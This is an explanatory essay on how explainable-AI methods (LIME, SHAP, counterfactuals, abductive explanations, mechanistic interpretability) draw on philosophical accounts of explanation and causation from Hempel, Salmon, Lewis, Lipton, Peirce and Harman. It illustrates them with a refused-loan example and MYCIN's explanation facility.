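# How explainable AI uses the philosophy of explanation and causation, and which works it cites

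## Explainable AI and the question of what an explanation is

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods for explaining to people why an AI system produced an output, such as a diagnosis, a photo label or a loan decision. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the name to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US military, but the need for explanations is older. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component that explained its advice. Doctors could read the rules MYCIN used, but the internal state of a modern machine-learning model can run to millions of interconnected variables, and listing them would not help anyone understand the output.

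Definitions of explainable AI vary in breadth. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term for an agent that reveals the causes behind its own or another agent's decisions. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, includes any paper on explaining or interpreting AI systems, even one that uses neither word, as long as others treat it as work on that subject. This broader definition covers researchers who call their subject "interpretability", some of whom borrow directly from philosophy.

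The field lacks an agreed idea of what an explanation is. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, report a widespread belief that XAI has no convincing unifying foundation. Martens and colleagues think that a good explanation depends so much on the recipient, the purpose and the setting that the problem is ill-defined as it stands. Philosophers have worked on the question for much longer, and XAI papers cite Carl Hempel on explanation by laws, David Lewis on causes and counterfactuals, and Peter Lipton on contrasts. They also cite the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern, whose work on causation has been taken up by philosophers.

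### One refused loan, explained four ways

A hypothetical example from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) helps show what the different methods produce. A bank's model adds an applicant's annual income to five times their savings and approves the loan if the total is at least 225,000 dollars. One applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 saved. The score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, so the model refuses the loan.

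This rule makes a good test case because readers can understand it without XAI. They can see the whole model, so they can check exactly what each kind of explanation includes and leaves out.

Feature attribution methods give each input a number for its contribution to the output, and the two best known are LIME and SHAP. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more. The fit balances accuracy near the case against the complexity of the formula. For the loan applicant, a formula fitted to the raw dollar amounts should give income and savings positive weights, with a dollar of savings counting about five times as much as a dollar of income.

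SHAP starts from the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take the difference between that average and the output for the case, and divide it among the inputs by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For a model that is just a weighted sum, and inputs that vary independently of each other, the share of input i is short enough to work out by hand:

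φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight that the model gives the input and xᵢ is the applicant's value. Suppose that the bank's average applicant earns 60,000 and has 35,000 saved, for an average score of 235,000. Income then gets +15,000, because this applicant earns more than average, and savings get 5 × (−10,000) = −50,000. The shares add up to −35,000, which is the distance from the average score to 200,000. Now suppose instead that the average applicant earns 90,000 and has 20,000 saved. Income gets −15,000 and savings get +25,000. Both signs have flipped, although the applicant, the rule and the refusal are all the same. (Income and savings are unlikely to be independent in any real population, so an actual calculation would be messier.)

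A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with people like the loan applicant in mind. For example, under the bank's rule, the applicant would have reached 225,000 and got the loan with an income of 100,000 or with savings of 30,000. Neither explanation refers to an average applicant. But someone has to decide what counts as a small change, because the rule doesn't determine whether 25,000 more in income is a bigger step than 5,000 more in savings.

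Formal explanations come with a logical guarantee. The main type is the abductive explanation (AXp), a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the current definition. For the loan, an income of 75,000 does not guarantee a refusal, since somebody with that income and large savings would pass. Savings of 25,000 do not guarantee one either, but the two values together do, so the AXp contains both. The AXp also depends on which values count as possible. If the bank's form capped savings at 29,000, nobody earning 75,000 could get past 220,000, so that income alone would guarantee a refusal.

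Formal explanations and attributions can contradict each other. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is on. When the first feature is off, the output is 3/2 or −1/2, depending on the second. If both are on, the first feature guarantees the output by itself, so it is the whole AXp, yet its SHAP score is 0. The second feature gets 0.25, although it makes no difference to the output as long as the first stays on. The arithmetic is right, and the averages happen to cancel for the feature that matters. Létoffé and colleagues regard this as a flaw in SHAP, and the two scores seem unlikely to help someone who wants to know why the model gave this output. A defender could reply that SHAP scores are meant to explain the output's distance from an average, which is true, but few people who receive a SHAP chart will know that.

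The last kind of output comes from mechanistic interpretability, the causal study of a network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for it: researchers must engage with the model's internal parts, and they must support causal claims by intervening on those parts. LIME and SHAP fail the first condition because they identify which inputs matter without examining the computation between input and output.

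To apply this to the loan, suppose the bank had trained a neural network that behaves like the rule, and a researcher suspects that one internal unit represents "five times savings". The researcher runs the network on a second applicant with 30,000 saved, records the unit's value, 150,000, and copies that value into the run for the first applicant. If the suspicion is right, the score becomes 75,000 + 150,000 = 225,000 and the refusal changes to an approval. If nothing changes, the researcher was wrong about the unit. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this operation an interchange intervention. They also place the work within XAI, whose basic aim they take to be explaining why a model makes its predictions.

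### What needs explaining, and what explains it

Philosophers call what is to be explained the explanandum, and what does the explaining the explanans. In the example, the explanandum seems to be the refusal, and the explanans some selection from the rule and the applicant's two numbers.

But it is easy to confuse one explanandum with another. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". The answer to the first is in the bank's calculation. The second is about the applicant's actual chances of repaying, which the calculation may do little to explain, since a model can predict well from proxies that don't affect repayment. In Martens and colleagues' experience, even data scientists who know causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart.

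The methods also explain different things. SHAP divides up the difference between a score and the average score. In the second population above, the applicant is 10,000 above the average, so the attributions sum to a positive number, which correctly accounts for the score but is confusing as an explanation of the refusal. The counterfactual explanation and the AXp do address the refusal, and the interchange intervention addresses how the network reached it. Some disputes about which method explains best are partly about what the method was supposed to explain.

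An explanans can also be false. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation for a credit decision that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it, and any philosopher in this debate would reject that explanation.

An explanans must be more than true, and the accounts differ over what else it needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, modern discussion begins with the deductive-nomological (D-N) account, and Hempel gave its most influential statement, partly in a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim. On this account, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular conditions. The refusal follows deductively from the bank's rule and the applicant's figures, so it has a D-N explanation if the bank's rule counts as a law.

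On the causal account, which Miller introduces with a line from Lewis, explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. This allows many different explanations of the same event, because the causal history of a refused loan, for example, includes the applicant's career and the bank's choice of threshold as well as the sum.

In Lipton's contrastive account, people ask "Why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is the alternative they compare it with. A good answer cites a difference between the two. Suppose the applicant asks why the bank refused this application but approved a neighbour's, when the neighbour earns the same but has 30,000 saved. The difference in savings fully answers the question. Income is irrelevant to it because both earn the same, although the D-N derivation needs both income and savings.

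Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was the first to treat it as a distinct form of reasoning. An applicant who cannot see the rule and concludes that the savings must have been too low is reasoning abductively. Abduction differs somewhat from the other ideas discussed here because it is more a way of arriving at an explanation than a view of what makes something an explanation.

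### What a citation to philosophy can do

An XAI paper that cites one of these philosophers may be doing any of three things, and they are worth keeping apart.

Explainable AI research may adopt a definition of a causal concept and implement it in a method. In Pearl's work, an intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Geiger and colleagues, citing Pearl among others, define this as replacing the variable's mechanism with a constant. The experiment with the copied unit does this inside a network, so a different definition would have led to a different experiment.

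A citation may instead motivate a design choice. Wachter and colleagues use the idea of the closest possible world, which is central to Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, to justify looking for the smallest change that would alter a decision. They do not adopt a philosophical measure of closeness. They note that philosophers have long debated such measures without reaching consensus, and they treat the question as outside their paper's scope. They describe their approach as closer in execution to Pearl's than to Lewis's.

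A citation may also acknowledge a tradition. In a footnote, the same paper cites works by Lewis, Lipton and Robert Nozick to support its remark that analytic philosophy has taken a broader view of knowledge than the machine-learning and legal literatures have. The remark is reasonable, but the method would work the same way without it.

A rough test is to take away the cited idea and ask what in the method would have to change, though the answer is not always clear. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) credits the contrastive explanation of formal XAI both to Miller and to Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues. In that literature, the term means a minimal set of features whose values, if free to vary, allow the output to change. For the loan, income is one such set and savings is another. The sets come from logic, while Miller contributes the point that people ask for contrasts. His work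 therefore seems to serve as motivation, though a stricter reader might call the citation an acknowledgement. Specialists also disagree about how the AXp relates to abduction as logicians define it. Létoffé and colleagues mention this controversy and side with those who consider the connection real.

Not every XAI method comes from philosophy. The formula for SHAP comes from game theory, and LIME in its usual form is a regression with a penalty for complexity. XAI draws on philosophy at particular points, through a fairly short list of works. In data up to December 2022, Jacovi found that ten works received 32% of the citations that computer-science papers on XAI made to philosophy.

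## Hempel's deductive account and the first expert systems, 1948 to the 1980s

Carl Hempel studied in Vienna with Rudolf Carnap and other logical positivists. He left Germany as Hitler's power grew and began working with Paul Oppenheim in Brussels, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim 1948) treats an explanation as an argument made up of sentences. The sentences of the explanans state laws and particular conditions, and the explanandum describes what is to be explained.

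"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) opens with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and laws entail the drop and the rise. The glass warms and widens first, which makes room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did.

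### Four conditions and the refused loan

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation, which they number R1 to R4:

- R1: The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- R2: The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
- R3: The explanans has empirical content, so that experiment or observation could in principle test it.
- R4: The sentences in the explanans are true.

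R4 requires the explaining statements to be true, not just strongly supported by evidence. Hempel and Oppenheim rejected the weaker requirement because it would allow an explanation to be correct for some years and then stop being correct when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

In the loan example, the bank's approval rule takes the place of a law, and the applicant's income and savings are the conditions. The refusal follows from the rule and these conditions, so the argument meets R1. It meets R3 because anyone could test the rule by submitting applications, and it meets R4 if the bank actually uses this rule.

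R2 is harder, because not every true generalization is a law. Hempel and Oppenheim imagine a basket that happens to contain only red apples. "Every apple in the basket is red" is true, but it doesn't explain why any one apple is red. They therefore bar fundamental laws from referring to particular objects, whether by name or through words like "lunar". The approval rule refers to one bank's model, so it cannot be a fundamental law.

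The approval rule may still be a derivative law, one that follows from more fundamental laws. Hempel and Oppenheim put a true generalization about free fall on the moon in this group, even though it refers to a particular object. The approval rule is similar, since it follows from the laws of electronics together with a description of the bank's computer and program. It also passes a test that the philosopher Wesley Salmon applies in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, that laws tell us what would have happened in other circumstances. The fact that all the apples in a group are yellow doesn't mean that a red apple would turn yellow if someone added it, whereas the approval rule does tell us that another 5,000 dollars in savings would have turned the refusal into an approval. The rule is therefore probably a derivative law, but only for as long as the bank keeps the program.

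Hempel and Oppenheim held that a fully adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had had it in time. They give the example of a car that overturned "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. This explanation is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. A letter to the applicant saying only "your savings were too low" would be incomplete by the same standard.

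Michael Scriven, an early critic, disagreed. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon retells an example in which a car radiator bursts because the car stood outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F. Scriven thought this explanation was already complete, and that the law about freezing water was needed only to justify it to someone who doubted it. Hempel allowed speakers to leave out a law that everybody knows, but counted it as part of the full explanation. A loan applicant usually does not know the bank's rule, so Hempel's allowance would not excuse leaving the rule out of the letter.

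### Explanation by probable laws

Many generalizations hold only most of the time, and no particular event follows deductively from a tendency. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, offered the first explicit model for such cases, and he improved it in 1965. An inductive-statistical explanation has this form, where r is a probability close to 1:

P(G | F) = r
b is F
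So, with probability r, b is G

Hempel's main example is John Jones, who recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection. Jones took penicillin, and most such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. But some strains resist the drug. If Jones had one of them, his chance of a quick recovery was close to zero, and an argument of the same form, also with true premises, would lead to the conclusion that he would not recover quickly. Valid deductive arguments with true premises cannot lead to opposite conclusions, because extra premises never make a valid argument invalid.

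Hempel responded with the requirement of maximal specificity. If b is known to belong to a narrower class F₁, the probability of G in F₁ must also be r, unless that probability follows from mathematics alone. Unlike a D-N explanation, a statistical explanation therefore counts as one only relative to what people know at the time.

If the loan applicant knows only that the bank refuses 90% of people with savings of 25,000 or less, they can give a statistical explanation of the refusal. Once they learn the rule and take their income into account, the probability of refusal becomes 1, and they can deduce the refusal instead. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the 90% reflects only the applicant's incomplete knowledge.

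### The flagpole, the salt and the pills

Critics soon found arguments that meet all four conditions but explain nothing. In one example, a 10-metre flagpole stands on level ground with the sun at 45 degrees. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 10 metres long, and this explains the shadow's length. The pole's height can also be deduced from the shadow's length, the sun's position and the same law, but few people would say that the shadow explains the pole's height.

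A similar problem arises in the loan example. Given a score of 200,000 and savings of 25,000, the bank's formula entails that the applicant earns 75,000, but the score does not explain the salary. The flagpole example shows that R1 fails as a test of explanation, because deductions can run from effect to cause as easily as from cause to effect. Requiring the conditions to come earlier than what they explain would not help much, since the pole and its shadow exist at the same time. Hempel considered such a requirement and decided against it.

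R2 requires a deduction to need its law, but it doesn't exclude a law that contains an irrelevant condition. In the hexed salt example, a sample of table salt dissolves in water after someone casts a "dissolving spell" on it. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the spell appears in a valid deduction from a true generalization. In another example, a man named John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant, and it is true that no man who takes them does. Both deductions satisfy R2 because each needs its law as worded, although the spell and the pills make no difference to the outcome. A bank could similarly attribute a refusal to the day of the week by citing the true generalization that it refuses everyone who applies on a Tuesday with a score below 225,000.

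Salmon notes that several technical devices can block such cases. An obvious one is to delete any condition that the result does not need. Because an AXp is minimal, it leaves out the spell and the Tuesday, but minimality doesn't solve the flagpole problem.

Other examples count against the link between explanation and prediction. A sharp fall in a barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, since atmospheric conditions cause both. Similarly, a lending model that predicts default from a proxy does not explain the default. An explanation can also fail to predict. Only about 25% of people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, a late form of the disease, so the safe prediction for any one of them is that they will not. Yet untreated syphilis explains the cases that occur, because nobody gets paresis without it. This does not count as an explanation under Hempel's statistical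 model, which requires the outcome to be highly probable.

Salmon's own solution, in his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, was that we explain an event by showing how it fits into a network of causes. The account has two stages. The first collects the factors that are statistically relevant to the event, meaning that they change its probability. The spell drops out here because

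P(dissolves | salt in water, hexed) = P(dissolves | salt in water)

and the pills drop out because they make no difference to a man's chance of pregnancy. Untreated syphilis stays in, since it raises the chance of paresis from zero to about a quarter.

The second stage explains these statistical relations by causal processes and their interactions. Salmon counts a process as causal if it can carry a mark. A car that scrapes a wall keeps the scratch, while the car's shadow, briefly distorted by the same wall, returns to its old shape. In the flagpole case, light travels from the sun to the ground and the pole blocks some of it. No causal process runs from the shadow to the pole's height, so the height helps explain the shadow but the shadow does not explain the height. The account needs both stages because a spoken spell sends real sound waves to the salt, so tracing causal processes alone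 would not rule out the spell as part of the explanation.

### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. Its knowledge was mostly if-then rules that the team had obtained from medical experts. Rule 009, for example, identifies an organism as Neisseria, with a certainty of 0.8, if it is round and gram-negative (a reaction to a standard laboratory stain). To reach a goal, such as identifying an organism, the program looked for rules that could do so. Any unknown condition in a rule became a new goal, which the program pursued through other rules or by asking the doctor.

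*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program recorded its goals, and the rules it had tried for each, in a "history tree". The command WHY moved up the tree towards the goal that a question served, and HOW moved down towards the evidence for a finding.

In their sample consultation, the doctor types WHY when asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The reply is that the answer will help determine the organism's category. The program has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, which uses the category to find the organism's identity. The doctor then asks HOW the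 program established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, and learns that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for this conclusion and 0.2 for an organism that lives without oxygen. Typing HOW for the stain produces the reply "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor answered.

This looks a lot like a D-N explanation. The doctor's answers serve as particular conditions, the rules serve as laws, and the program derives its conclusion from both. Whether it is one depends on the explanandum.

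Suppose the doctor wants to know why MYCIN concluded that the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The rules and the doctor's answers entail that the program would conclude this, just as the bank's formula entails the refusal. The trace is also true, because it records the rules the program used. WHY partly fits Hempel's account too, although it explains a question by the goal the question serves. Hempel and Oppenheim counted a person's desires and beliefs among the conditions that precede an action, and a goal stored in a program can play the same role.

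If the doctor instead wants to know why the patient's organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, the trace is a poor explanation. The rules give the conclusion a value of only 0.8, and this number expresses how strongly the experts believe it, whereas Hempel's r is a statistical probability. The rules also infer the kind of bacterium from how it stains, although the kind causes the staining, just as one can infer a flagpole's height from the shadow it casts. Diagnostic rules lead from signs to causes, so replaying them gives the doctor reasons to believe the diagnosis without explaining what it describes.

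*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's 1984 book on the program, attributes many of MYCIN's poor answers to a lack of "support knowledge", the links that explain why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. Rule 037, for example, connects the place of infection with a family of bacteria but gives no reason for the connection. William Clancey, who worked on the explanation component, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules condense models of disease and that only those models can support them. Similarly, on Hempel and Oppenheim's account, we explain a narrow regularity by deducing it from a more general law. Clancey later regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows" and thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

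### What the builders had read

Bruce Buchanan, a leader of the MYCIN project, had probably read Hempel on explanation. He earned a doctorate in philosophy at Michigan State University in 1966, according to the IT History Society. Philosophie.ch's *Bruce G. Buchanan* lists his paper "Mechanizing the Search for Explanatory Hypotheses" in a 1983 volume of the Philosophy of Science Association's proceedings.

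The group's 1984 book also cites Hempel, but for an essay on confirmation, which is about when evidence supports a hypothesis. That topic is more relevant to MYCIN's certainty factors than to its WHY and HOW commands. The book cites the essay from the 1965 collection *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, which also contains Hempel's fullest treatment of explanation, so the group could have read that too.

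The team's own history gives a different origin for the explanations. To help with debugging, Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings, the group realized that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. The history calls a 1973 paper by G. Anthony Gorry a landmark. Gorry had worked on a program for kidney failure, and argued that an expert must be able to see the steps and facts behind a program's advice in order to correct them. The history mentions no philosopher of explanation, and WHY and HOW do not depend on Hempel's account.

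Mattioli and colleagues argue that philosophy and AI each moved from deductive to statistical explanation, independently of each other. In philosophy, the deductive-nomological account gave way to Hempel's statistical model and then to Salmon's work. In AI, expert systems such as MYCIN, which inferred their outputs from readable rules, gave way to opaque models, which researchers explain by statistical approximation, as LIME does.

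The parallel alone does not show whether either field borrowed from the other, and Mattioli and colleagues do not claim that one did, but Buchanan's training shows that ideas could have passed between them. The parallel is also rather loose, because Hempel published his statistical model 11 years before the first journal article on MYCIN, and MYCIN's supposedly deductive rules carried certainty factors. Formal XAI, which Mattioli and colleagues also discuss, has since returned to deduction.

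The two fields also turned to statistics for different reasons. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon denies that explanations must be deductive, partly because modern physics suggests that the universe is indeterministic. Most models that LIME explains are deterministic but too complicated for anyone to follow, so their users have to rely on statistics, like the loan applicant who knows only the refusal rate.

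### The advice against Hempel

In a section of *Explainable AI* called "Where not to go", Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) advised XAI researchers not to build on Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive model or on a psychological model by Harold Kelley. They wrote that researchers had found the deductive model "inconsistent in many ways", and that cognitive and social scientists no longer consider either model a valid account of human explanation. They also examined a workshop's reading list and found that only one of 17 papers on explainable AI based its algorithm on research into how people explain things, and they pointed readers to such research.

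Hempel and Oppenheim proposed the D-N account as a norm for science. They distinguish a feeling of familiarity from theoretical understanding, which consists in seeing an event as a case of a general regularity, and they refuse to judge explanations by familiarity because it varies from person to person. The account is a poor description of how people explain things, since Miller and colleagues report that people usually select one or two causes and leave the listener to fill in the rest. But evidence about people's habits cannot refute a norm like this, just as people's mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic.

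There are two better reasons for the advice. The flagpole and salt examples count against the D-N account as a norm because they show that it accepts arguments that do not explain. XAI also aims to explain things to people, and an account that leaves out the listener gives no way to determine which part of a long deduction a loan applicant needs to hear. Some philosophers of science have nonetheless defended the classical accounts for use in XAI.

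R4, at least, is worth keeping. Miller and colleagues report that the probability of a cited cause being true is not people's most important criterion for judging an explanation, and that people disproportionately prefer simple explanations to likelier ones. A method that aimed only to satisfy those preferences could give the loan applicant a short, plausible and false reason. The applicant might well be content with that explanation, but it would fail R4 because it is false.

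## Abduction, from Peirce to minimal sufficient reasons

Explanations in formal XAI follow strictly from the model, yet researchers call the main type "abductive". Charles Sanders Peirce coined that word for a kind of non-deductive inference, and it reached XAI through later philosophy and diagnostic programs.

### Peirce and Harman

Peirce worked on abduction for more than fifty years, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, people often complain that no coherent picture emerges from his writings. In 1878 he presented it as a weak inference that turns a deduction around. If all the beans from a bag are white, and some beans are white, one may infer that those beans came from the bag. His later schema starts from a surprise:

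- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
- So there is reason to suspect A.

For example, an applicant with a good salary but little savings is surprised when a bank refuses a loan. If the bank gave savings a lot of weight, the refusal would be a matter of course, so the applicant has reason to suspect that it does.

Peirce thought that abduction was the only form of reasoning that introduces new ideas. Abduction supplies a hypothesis, deduction derives testable consequences from it, and induction evaluates it. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema cannot introduce an idea, because A already appears in its second premise. The applicant must have thought of savings before drawing the inference. Frankfurt also considered the weaker reading that abduction only selects hypotheses worth testing, but rejected it because infinitely many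 hypotheses could account for the same fact. The encyclopedia suggests in reply that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it, so perhaps only a handful would explain it satisfactorily.

Gilbert Harman introduced "inference to the best explanation" in a 1965 paper of that name. In this inference, someone concludes that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other. Harman's main aim was to show that generalizing from observed cases is warranted only when the generalization best explains those cases. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes his brief guidance on what makes a hypothesis better, which mentions whether it is simpler, is more plausible, explains more and is less ad hoc.

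Harman wrote that his inference "corresponds approximately" to abduction, in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* reproduces. But Peirce's schema supports only a suspicion that a hypothesis is true, whereas Harman's inference concludes that it is true. Harman also requires comparing the hypothesis with rivals, and Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation. The applicant's suspicion that savings matter fits Peirce's schema, but Harman's inference would also require the applicant to rule out other explanations, such as a clerical error.

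Harman's stronger conclusion is easier to attack because, as Mattioli and colleagues note, all the explanations anyone has thought of may be wrong, including the best one.

### Diagnosis by computer

MYCIN's rules led from signs to causes. A diagnosis program can instead store knowledge of which causes produce which effects, and search for causes that would produce the observed signs. John and Susan Josephson's 1994 book *Abductive Inference* describes programs that look for the best explanation of a set of data, including one that identifies antibodies from blood test results. Their idea of abduction is close to Harman's, since both involve comparing a hypothesis with its rivals.

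Logic-based abduction, whose complexity Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob analysed in 1995, has a more exact definition. It starts with a background theory F, a set of possible hypotheses and some observations E. A set S of those hypotheses explains E if it meets two conditions:

F and S are consistent
F and S together entail E

Suppose the theory states that a flat battery stops a car from starting and puts out its lights, and that an empty tank also stops it from starting. If the car does not start, either cause explains this. If the lights are out too, an empty tank alone does not explain both. When several explanations remain, programs usually look for the smallest, or for the one with the lowest weight, using weights that someone has assigned to the hypotheses. Harman's idea of the "best" explanation includes much more than size or assigned weight.

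Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis starts from a description of how a device behaves when all its parts work. If the device behaves otherwise, Reiter looks for conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts that includes at least one from every conflict, called a minimal hitting set. Explanations in logic-based abduction must entail the observations, but Reiter's diagnoses only have to be consistent with them. Formal XAI takes its entailment condition from logic-based abduction and its hitting sets from Reiter.

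### AXps, CXps and hitting sets

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied logic-based abduction to XAI and believed they were the first to do so. The theory is the model, written as a set of logical or numerical constraints. The hypotheses are the feature values of one input, and the observation is the model's output. The consistency condition holds automatically because the model did receive this input, so only entailment needs checking.

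Write κ for the model, v for the input and c for its output. A set of features α guarantees the output if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in α, then κ(x) = c

An AXp is a set of this kind that would lose the guarantee if it lost any feature. Other researchers call it a "sufficient reason" or a "prime implicant explanation". Its counterpart is the contrastive explanation of formal XAI (CXp), a minimal set of features β whose change can alter the output:

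for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside β, and κ(x) ≠ c

A CXp usually has no particular foil, unlike the contrasts Lipton discusses, because any other output will do. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that the definition is easy to adapt to a chosen alternative.

Suppose a second bank approves a loan if the applicant has a job (x₁) and either savings (x₂) or a guarantor (x₃). The rule is "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)". An applicant with all three, the input (1,1,1), gets the loan. The table gives the test result for each set of one or two features.

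| Features | Does fixing only these guarantee approval? | Can changing only these lead to refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| {1} job | No | Yes |
| {2} savings | No | No |
| {3} guarantor | No | No |
| {1,2} job and savings | Yes | Yes |
| {1,3} job and guarantor | Yes | Yes |
| {2,3} savings and guarantor | No | Yes |

The AXps are {1,2} and {1,3}, the smallest sets that guarantee approval. The CXps are {1} and {2,3}, the smallest sets whose change can lead to refusal. {1,2} is not a CXp because changing the job alone is enough.

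Each AXp shares at least one feature with every CXp, and each family consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. If a set of features shares none with some CXp, fixing the set leaves that whole CXp free to change, so the output can change too. Conversely, if fixing a set does not guarantee the output, changes to the features outside it can alter the output, so those features contain a CXp that shares no feature with the set. The sets that guarantee the output are therefore exactly those that hit every CXp, and the minimal ones are the AXps. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that the CXps are the minimal sets that hit every AXp.

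This duality lets researchers compute whichever family is easier and derive the other from it. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all the CXps of a decision tree can be found in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. No such result holds for finding all the AXps. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that computing contrastive examples and finding their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the smallest explanation.

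Ignatiev and colleagues find a single AXp by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time. A solver checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the output, and if they don't, the dropped feature is restored. For the approved applicant, the job has to stay, savings can be dropped, and the guarantor then has to stay, which leaves {1,3}. Trying the guarantor before savings would give {1,2}.

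The order matters even more for images. Ignatiev and colleagues explained how small neural networks told handwritten digits apart, such as 1 from 3. When they tried to drop pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the resulting explanations consisted of pixels from the bottom of the image. They called these explanations logically correct but admitted that they might not satisfy users, since they give no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Trying to drop the pixels far from the centre first gave a different explanation with an equally good guarantee. Harman's inference would require a reason to prefer one of the two, which the definition of an AXp does not provide.

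### Whether the name fits

An AXp looks more like one of Hempel's deductive explanations than like Peirce's abduction, because the output follows from the model and the feature values. In Peirce's schema, A is a hypothesis that nobody yet knows to be true, but the bank already knows that the applicant has a job and savings. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) cites Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 paper as evidence that interest in formalizing explanations is much older than XAI.

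Defenders of the name can reply that it comes from logic-based abduction, whose definition always included entailment. On this view, a solver uses deduction only to check a candidate, while the search runs backwards from an output to whatever would produce it.

The reply explains where the word comes from, and an AXp does solve an abduction problem as logicians define one. But it is a special case in which the hypotheses are limited to one applicant's known feature values, which leaves nothing to guess about the applicant. Ignatiev and colleagues also describe a more general version, much closer to Peirce's abduction, in which the hypotheses include every possible value of every feature. Given only the fact that the bank had approved someone, a program could then search for the kinds of applicant the bank would approve, without information about which kind had applied.

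The choice of hypotheses also lets AXps avoid the flagpole problem. The constraints that encode a model often let one deduce an input from an output, just as one can deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow. An AXp never does this, because only inputs count as hypotheses. This restriction is set in advance by the person who sets up the problem and doesn't follow from the logic.

On a separate view, it is the recipient of an explanation who reasons abductively. The second bank accepts a guarantor in place of savings. Suppose it tells the applicant only that having a job and savings guaranteed the approval. The applicant might wrongly conclude that the bank requires both, since this simple rule would account for what it said.

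Even the complete list of AXps and CXps for this applicant determines the bank's decision in only five of the eight possible cases. It leaves open, for example, whether the bank would approve someone with savings but no job and no guarantor. Someone who reads the list and concludes that the bank always requires a job is making an inference to the best explanation. The conclusion happens to be true, but the solver does not guarantee it. This view is compatible with calling the AXp itself deductive, and it seems to preserve more of what Peirce meant.

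### The cost of a guarantee

Finding one AXp takes at most one solver check per feature, although a single check can be slow. Finding the smallest AXp is usually much harder. The number of checks grows exponentially in the worst case, and computer scientists generally believe the problem is harder than NP-complete problems.

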